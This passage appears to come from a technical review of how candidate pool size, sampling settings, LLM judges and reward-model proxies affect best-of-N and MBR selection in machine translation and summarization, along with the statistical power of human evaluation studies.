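MetricX shows no loss from the larger pool in any of the six cases, GEMBA shows a loss in three, and ChrF++ in five. For Hy-MT2 on WMT25, whether the curve rises or falls depends on the evaluator. The differences are small (0.23 GEMBA points is about one minor error in four segments), and there are no human ratings to show which evaluator is right. Still, GEMBA clearly doesn't just reproduce the learned metrics' results, and the losses it shows are mostly for the strongest generator.

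LLM judges also tend to overrate text from their own model family. This might raise TranslateGemma's scores relative to the other two generators, but it should matter much less when comparing pool sizes, since the same model wrote every candidate in those comparisons.

An automatic judge used to select outputs can no longer evaluate them independently. Pombal and colleagues used MBR decoding for Chinese-to-English translation with two older judges, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, and found the familiar pattern. The table shows each score's change from greedy decoding, and positive values are improvements in every column.

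| Selected by | chrF | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | −0.93 | +0.74 | +0.04 | +0.24 |
| Prometheus 2 | −2.81 | −0.80 | +0.52 | +0.08 |
| InstructScore | −2.56 | −0.58 | +0.12 | +1.21 |

When either judge selected the outputs, its own score rose a lot, the other judge's rose a little, and COMET's fell. Both judges also gave slightly higher scores to COMET's selections, so they share some of its biases or some of its ability to detect quality.

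This already affects public evaluations. WMT's organisers included GEMBA-ESA in 2025 partly to reduce the advantage of systems that use reranking, but some participants had used GEMBA-ESA as a reward model. Two of the five evaluators behind the automatic ranking were LLM judges, and the ranking still put Shy-hunyuan-MT first for almost every language pair.

### A large reward model in place of people

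For summaries and other text that reward models score, researchers have gone further and replaced human judges with a larger model throughout the experiment. Gao and colleagues did this in 2022 with responses to instructions. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the judge and trained smaller reward models on its comparison labels. A small model then selected the best of N responses, and the judge scored the selected response. Because the experiment defines the judge's score as true quality, the team could measure the whole curve of quality against N at almost no cost.

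The judge's score rose and then fell, and a simple formula fitted it well:

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here KL is the distance between the winners and the generator's ordinary outputs, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon that rise slows. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues worked out the formula using pools of up to about 1,000 and then found that it also predicted results for pools of up to 60,000. Larger selection models had a higher α and a lower β.

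For the noisy metric described earlier, the gain in quality divided by d stays between 0.52 and 0.53 at every pool size from 8 to 1,024, so β is practically zero for pure noise. A clearly positive β therefore points to something other than noise.

The formula also shows why a peak is hard to find. If α = 0.6 and β = 0.15, quality peaks at d = 2, or about 147 candidates, with a gain of 0.60. At 1,024 candidates the gain is still 0.57, and people would need to make an enormous number of comparisons to detect that drop. The position of the peak is also very sensitive to β, because N grows exponentially with d². If β is 10% higher, the peak moves to 73 candidates, and if it is 10% lower, to about 380. Halving β moves it to 24 million. Even a good fit for one reward model is therefore little help in predicting where the peak would be for another.

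A smooth formula can miss rare faults. In the earlier example with 1 very bad output in 1,000, quality peaks at 29 candidates and has fallen sharply by 1,024. When fitted to that example's values at N = 8 and N = 32, the formula puts the peak at a few hundred candidates and predicts a gain of about 0.7 at 1,024.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used a similar design to test whether several reward models are safer than one. Their tasks included Reddit TL;DR summarization, and the judge was a larger reward model from the same T5 family as the selection models. Reward models that did equally well on ordinary data often disagreed about optimized outputs. Combining several models improved the results, more so when the models came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in their fine-tuning seed. This supports the idea that models built on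 the same encoder make some of the same errors.

As with MBR's stand-in references, averaging can't remove an error that all the models share. For k equally noisy models whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of error variance left after averaging is

$$\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{k}.$$

Averaging five models whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.7 leaves 76% of a single model's error variance, and averaging a thousand would still leave 70%. Eisenstein and colleagues found that every combination of models still had some exploitable faults, because all the models made similar mistakes.

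If the judge and the selection model both overrate long summaries, the judge rewards the extra length, and its curve will fall too late or not at all. A fall in the judge's curve is therefore better evidence than a continued rise. In Gao and colleagues' design, the selection models also learn from a judge whose labels are always consistent, whereas human labelers often disagree. Real human labels would produce a weaker selection model and probably a different curve.

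A large judge model is good for comparing designs, such as one reward model with five, and for showing the general shape of a curve under known conditions. Before using the curve's peak to make a claim about human readers, someone would have to check that the judge agrees with people about the candidates selected from large pools. Agreement on ordinary samples isn't enough, because the selection metrics in the human studies also agreed with people on ordinary samples.

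## How robust are the reported curves?

Most human studies of selected outputs cover a single pool size, not the three or more that a curve requires. Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes (2023), in *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*, had professional translators compare six ways of sampling candidates, but always with 1,024 of them. *Quality-Aware Translation Models* (2023) plots automatic scores for MBR at a range of pool sizes, while its MQM scores for MBR all come from pools of 50. These are the main human-judged studies:

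| Study | Task and generator | Selected by | N rated by people | Segments and raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Reddit summaries, 1.3B model | ROUGE, reward models | Several, up to 2,048 | Hired labelers | ROUGE peaked early, then fell |
| Freitag and colleagues, 2021 | Translation, 375M model | MBR with BLEURT and others | 1,000 | 4 and 5 professionals | BLEURT beat beam search into German |
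| *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, 2022 | Translation, large and small models | QE metrics, MBR with COMET | 200, or 50 for MBR | 300 per pair, professionals | Tuned mixture helped, single QE metric didn't |
| *RMBR*, 2022 | Translation, German to English | MBR with COMET and others | 30 | 500, three annotators | Small gain with COMET |
| Three reranking studies, 2022 | Summaries | Trained rerankers | One size each | 30 to 50 per dataset, 2 or 3 students | Reranking beat the default |
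| Freitag and colleagues, 2023 | Translation, 581M model | MBR with BLEURT | 1,024 | 4 to 7 professionals per pair | Better than beam search in four directions |
| Kovacs and colleagues, 2024 | Translation, Gemini 1.0 Pro | MetricX and others | 128 | 400 per pair, one rater per source | Combined metrics helped, MetricX alone didn't |
| Tan and colleagues, 2025 | Translation, Qwen2.5 | CometKiwi | 1 and 1,024 | 50 per model, four annotators | 1,024 beat one sample |
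| Wu and colleagues, 2026 | Translation, Qwen3-32B | CometKiwi-XL | 30 | Bilingual comparison | Winner of 30 beat the first attempt |

Only the 2020 summaries have a proper human-judged curve. For translation, the shape of the curve between 1 and 1,024 candidates is known only from automatic metrics.

### Equal N, different pools

Two pools of 1,024 can differ a lot if different samplers produced them. Epsilon sampling draws the next token with probability

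$$q(y_t) \propto \begin{cases} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\tau} & \text{if } p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The cutoff ε removes unlikely tokens. A temperature τ below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, and one above 1 evens out the probabilities.

The cutoff matters because the probabilities of unlikely tokens add up. In one English-to-German example from the 2023 study, only five of the 32,000 tokens had a probability of at least 2%, but the rest had a combined probability of 21.4%. If ten positions in a sentence had this distribution, a sample drawn without the cutoff would have a 91% chance of containing at least one unlikely token.

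Freitag and colleagues ran MBR with BLEURT on each kind of pool, then collected MQM ratings for German and Chinese, into and out of English. These are simple averages over the four directions, and lower MQM is better:

| Candidates | BLEURT | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, no selection | 69.2 | 2.79 |
| Epsilon, τ = 1 | 73.0 | **2.19** |
| Ten likeliest tokens, τ = 1 | 73.4 | 2.38 |
| Fifty likeliest tokens, τ = 1 | 73.5 | 2.48 |
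| Nucleus, τ = 1.5 | 73.4 | 2.53 |
| Unrestricted, τ = 1 | 73.4 | 2.54 |
| Epsilon, τ = 2 | **73.8** | 2.57 |

The improvement over beam search ranges from 0.22 to 0.61 points, even with the same metric, generators and pool size. Of the six pools, the one with the highest BLEURT score had the worst MQM score, and the one with the lowest BLEURT score had the best. Raising the temperature increased the selection metric's score but made quality worse, which is the effect people fear from a larger N.

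One of the study's three printed examples is a German sentence about a security service monitoring a curfew. MBR on epsilon samples returned "A security guard supervises the curfew." When sampling was limited to the ten most likely tokens at each step, MBR returned "A security guard keeps watch over the area", which reads well but omits the curfew. The translators marked "area" as a major error. The generator had given "area" a probability below 2%, as it had every major error in the three examples, but three examples are too few to tell how often the cutoff prevents an error.

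Temperature also changes how many different translations a pool contains. If translation y has probability p(y), the expected number of distinct candidates is

$$D(N) = \sum_y \big[\,1 - (1 - p(y))^N\,\big].$$

An invented sentence whose translation involves 12 independent choices between two words has 4,096 possible translations. In this example, the generator produces one of the two words 80% of the time at each choice.

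| Temperature | Chance of the preferred word | Distinct, N = 128 | Distinct, N = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 31 | 99 |
| 1 | 80% | 94 | 416 |
| 2 | 67% | 122 | 747 |

At temperature 0.5, a pool of 1,024 offers about as many different translations as a pool of 128 at temperature 1. A cutoff that rules out the less likely word in two of the 12 places also reduces variety, leaving only 1,024 possible translations. A curve may therefore flatten at 200 candidates because the sampler has run out of new translations, rather than because the metric no longer helps select better ones.

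The 2023 study did not publish counts of distinct candidates. It reports that 1,024 epsilon samples cover more of the generator's total probability than other samples, and suggests they may be more diverse. But covered probability is a poor substitute for a count, because a sampler that avoids very unlikely sentences can cover more probability with fewer distinct translations.

The best temperature also depends on the pool size. On BLEURT, lower temperatures did better in small pools under all the sampling methods, and higher ones mostly caught up with or overtook them in large pools. At temperature 2, however, MBR on 1,024 unrestricted samples scored only 45 on BLEURT, compared with 74.4 for beam search into German.

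Tan and colleagues kept the temperature at 1.0 for every pool size, and Garcia Gilabert and colleagues used a single epsilon cutoff of 0.005, a quarter of the cutoff in the 2023 study. Nobody knows how much of the rise in these curves would disappear if the sampling settings were tuned for each pool size.

Even the generator's training can change the result. Label smoothing, a common training technique, shifts some probability from the correct token to all the others. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* reports that turning it off for a small generator improved COMET scores with unrestricted samples but worsened them with nucleus samples. Both MBR studies by Freitag's group trained their generators without label smoothing, which may help explain why unrestricted samples worked better for them.

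Duplicates don't affect which translation best-of-N selects, but under MBR a translation that appears 60 times counts 60 times as a stand-in reference. Freitag's group kept the copies so that likely translations would count for more. Kamigaito and colleagues separated the roles of candidate and reference by holding the candidates at 64 epsilon samples and varying only the stand-in references, from 4 to 64, with five sampling methods. For translation, though, they used COMET both to select and to evaluate.

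### Many points from one pool

Generating a new pool for every point on a curve would take a lot of compute. Tan and colleagues instead drew each smaller pool five times from the same 1,024 candidates, and Garcia Gilabert and colleagues did so 20 times. The BLEURT curve from 2021 also comes from one list of candidates per sentence.

Drawing random subsets from a single pool of 1,024 candidates doesn't bias the averages, since a random subset of independent draws is itself a set of independent draws, but it does make the curves look more certain than they are. Redrawing the subsets averages out the variation between subsets, but not the variation that comes from having sampled only one pool. At N = 1,024 there is only one possible subset, so five redraws give identical results. The smoothness of a curve is also weak evidence that it is precise, because neighbouring points share so many candidates.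 Error bars should come from resampling the source sentences.

The problem is worse for claims about single sentences. Suppose a pool contains one excellent candidate that is always chosen over the others, and the rest are equally good. A random subset of n candidates contains the excellent one with probability n/1,024, so the expected score rises linearly with n, and the sentence reaches 95% of its total gain at 973 candidates. A second pool for the same sentence might lack that candidate and show no gain at all. Some of the variation in saturation points between sentences must come from this kind of luck. Drawing a second pool of 1,024 candidates for each sentence would show how much.

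Drawing the smaller pool from the larger one reduces the rating work in human studies. When a pool of 512 is a random half of a pool of 1,024, best-of-N with no ties selects the same winner from both 50% of the time. Raters therefore need to judge only one output for about half the sentences.

### Generators, languages and metrics

Two translation studies collected human ratings for several sizes of the same kind of generator, and their results seem to conflict. Selection made the smaller model's translations worse in the 2021 study, but the smaller models gained the most in the 2025 study. The baselines probably explain much of the difference, because the 2021 study compared its selected translations with beam search and the 2025 study compared them with a single random sample.

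Human ratings are even scarcer for languages with less training data. People have rated selected translations into Swahili, Hausa and Malayalam, but only at N = 128, and nobody has rated the Icelandic ones. So it is unclear whether reversals happen at smaller pool sizes in such languages, as the wrong-language errors would suggest.

Only the 2021 work compared older and newer versions of a metric on the same candidate pool. Translations selected with the newer COMET-QE were clearly worse than those selected with the older one. Translations selected with the newer BLEURT were slightly worse into German and slightly better into English. A newer metric is therefore not necessarily safer for selecting translations. No known study has had people compare the translations selected with successive versions of MetricX or CometKiwi.

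### How much do raters disagree?

The two MBR studies by Freitag's group allow a check on rater consistency, because both had professionals apply the same MQM scheme to the same human translations of the 2021 test set. The English-to-German translation scored 0.39 in the 2021 study and 0.55 in the 2023 study. The German-to-English translation scored 0.45 and then 1.26, nearly three times as many error points. The two studies may have covered different segments, but absolute MQM levels clearly don't carry over from one study to another. A curve that combined N = 128 from one paper with N = 1,000 from another would therefore be unreliable.

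Raters also differ within a study. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag and colleagues report the average score that each of six professionals gave:

| | Most lenient rater | Strictest rater |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 1.69 | 2.45 |
| Chinese to English | 3.50 | 6.27 |

The raters worked on different documents, so some of the spread in their scores comes from the texts. Even so, the 0.76-point gap between raters in German is about twice the 0.37-point gain from MBR with BLEURT v0.2. If one person rated the winners at N = 8 and another rated those at N = 128, a difference in strictness alone could create or hide a reversal.

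Kovacs and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning one rater to each source. Tan and colleagues had all four annotators rate all 50 segments, which reduces the influence of any one person's taste, but 50 segments is still a small sample.

People disagree about which of two summaries is better even when they label carefully. Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%, ±4 points).

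MQM totals also depend on the error weights. MQM's developers tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it gave a good balance between stable rankings and the ability to tell systems apart. They did not base the weight on how much such errors bother readers. The choice of weights matters when selection trades one kind of error for another, as when selecting with MetricX improved style at the cost of accuracy.

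The amount of context raters saw may also have affected the results. In the Gemini study, raters saw the whole document for German and Chinese but judged single sentences for the other four languages. On average, MetricX selection was 0.38 points worse than greedy decoding for the two language pairs with context and 0.05 points better for the four without. Selecting each sentence separately could make a document inconsistent, for example by switching between two terms for the same thing, and raters can only notice this with context. But the two groups also differed in language and type of text, so the study doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

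### How many segments would a study need?

When the same segments receive ratings under two conditions, the number required to detect an average difference δ is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the differences between paired scores. The two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning that the study would detect a real difference of that size four times out of five.

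For example, if the paired standard deviation is 3 MQM points, detecting a difference of 0.25 takes about 1,130 segments. Two translations that differ by one major error in 36% of segments would produce about that standard deviation. The Gemini study had 400 segments per language pair, enough to detect a difference of 0.42. With 300 segments, the smallest detectable difference would be 0.49.

The Gemini study's published significance levels provide a check on the assumed paired standard deviation of 3 points. If a difference of 0.59 over 400 segments has a p-value between 0.001 and 0.01, the paired standard deviation must be between 3.6 and 4.6. The table shows this calculation for four comparisons with greedy decoding. It assumes that the significance marks on the human scores stand for the same p-values as the marks in the paper's table of metric scores.

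| Language pair and selection | Difference in MQM | Implied standard deviation | Segments to detect 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Swahili, average rank | −0.28 | 2.2–2.8 | 600–1,000 |
| English to Malayalam, average rank | −0.43 | 3.3–4.4 | 1,400–2,400 |
| Chinese to English, MetricX | +0.59 | 3.6–4.6 | 1,600–2,600 |
| English to German, CometKiwi-XXL | +0.74 | 5.7–7.5 | 4,100–7,100 |

An estimate of 3 points is reasonable for some languages but too optimistic for German and Chinese. With all six language pairs pooled, the study had enough power to detect a difference of about 0.25, so its overall result is far more reliable than its result for any single language.

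By contrast, the epsilon-sampling study reports a gap of only 0.09 points in English to German as significant at p = 0.001. The test set has 1,002 sentences, so with one score per sentence, the standard deviation of the paired differences would have to be about 0.9 or less. That would allow the two translations to differ by a full major error in at most about 1 sentence in 30. The standard deviation would be lower if each sentence's score averaged several raters, or if both methods often chose the same translation, but the paper doesn't state how many segments or ratings the test used. Its larger gaps deserve more trust than the one of 0.09.

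Freitag and colleagues used another method to estimate the required number of ratings, simulating smaller rating projects from their MQM data. They needed 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English to get a ranking of systems that closely matched the full one (an expected rank correlation of at least 0.9). Those figures are for ranking many systems, some of them nearly tied, without the same rater for each source. Comparing two pool sizes with matched raters should take fewer ratings. In the simulations, 900 ratings reproduced the full ranking better when they covered three consecutive sentences from each of many documents than when they covered longer stretches from a few.

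Detecting a change in the curve's slope is harder than detecting a difference between two points. Consider a test of whether the gain from 64 to 512 candidates is smaller than the gain from 8 to 64. It depends on

$$H(512) - 2H(64) + H(8).$$

If the rating errors at the three sizes are independent and equally large, this quantity has three times the variance of a simple difference. With the assumed 3 points, detecting a change of 0.25 would take about 3,400 segments, each rated at three pool sizes.

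Shared pools can reduce the work considerably. Suppose a study compares the winners of 512 and 1,024 candidates, with the smaller pool inside the larger one. Both pools have the same winner for half the source sentences, so half the differences are zero. If the remaining differences have a standard deviation of 3 points, the study needs about 565 source sentences, and people have to compare translations for only about 280 of them.

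### Which way do the design choices lean?

Several common choices make gains more likely to appear:

- **The baseline.** Some comparisons use a single random sample instead of greedy or beam search output.
- **The languages and texts.** Most human ratings cover well-resourced languages, often with news, which is what the metrics know best.
- **The tuning.** The epsilon-sampling team chose its settings on the same English-to-German test set that the translators later rated. The other three directions are a cleaner test, and the main result held there too.
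- **Publication.** A team that tries reranking and finds nothing has little reason to write it up, and nobody has counted such cases.

Other choices favour finding failures, because researchers who study metric faults pick conditions that expose them. The worst human result for QE reranking, for example, came from 1,000 unrestricted samples. Using a strong generator's greedy output as the baseline also leaves selection less to improve. Studies with many comparisons produce some significant losses and gains by chance. The Gemini study compares selected or reference translations with greedy decoding more than 50 times across individual language pairs, so two or three differences would be significant at the 5% level even if selection changed nothing.

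Using automatic scores to choose what humans rate can hide either result. The epsilon-sampling team picked most of its settings by BLEURT and included epsilon sampling at temperature 1 mainly as a comparison for temperature 2. The translators rated that comparison setting best. If the team had sent them only the top-scoring epsilon setting, it would have missed its main finding.
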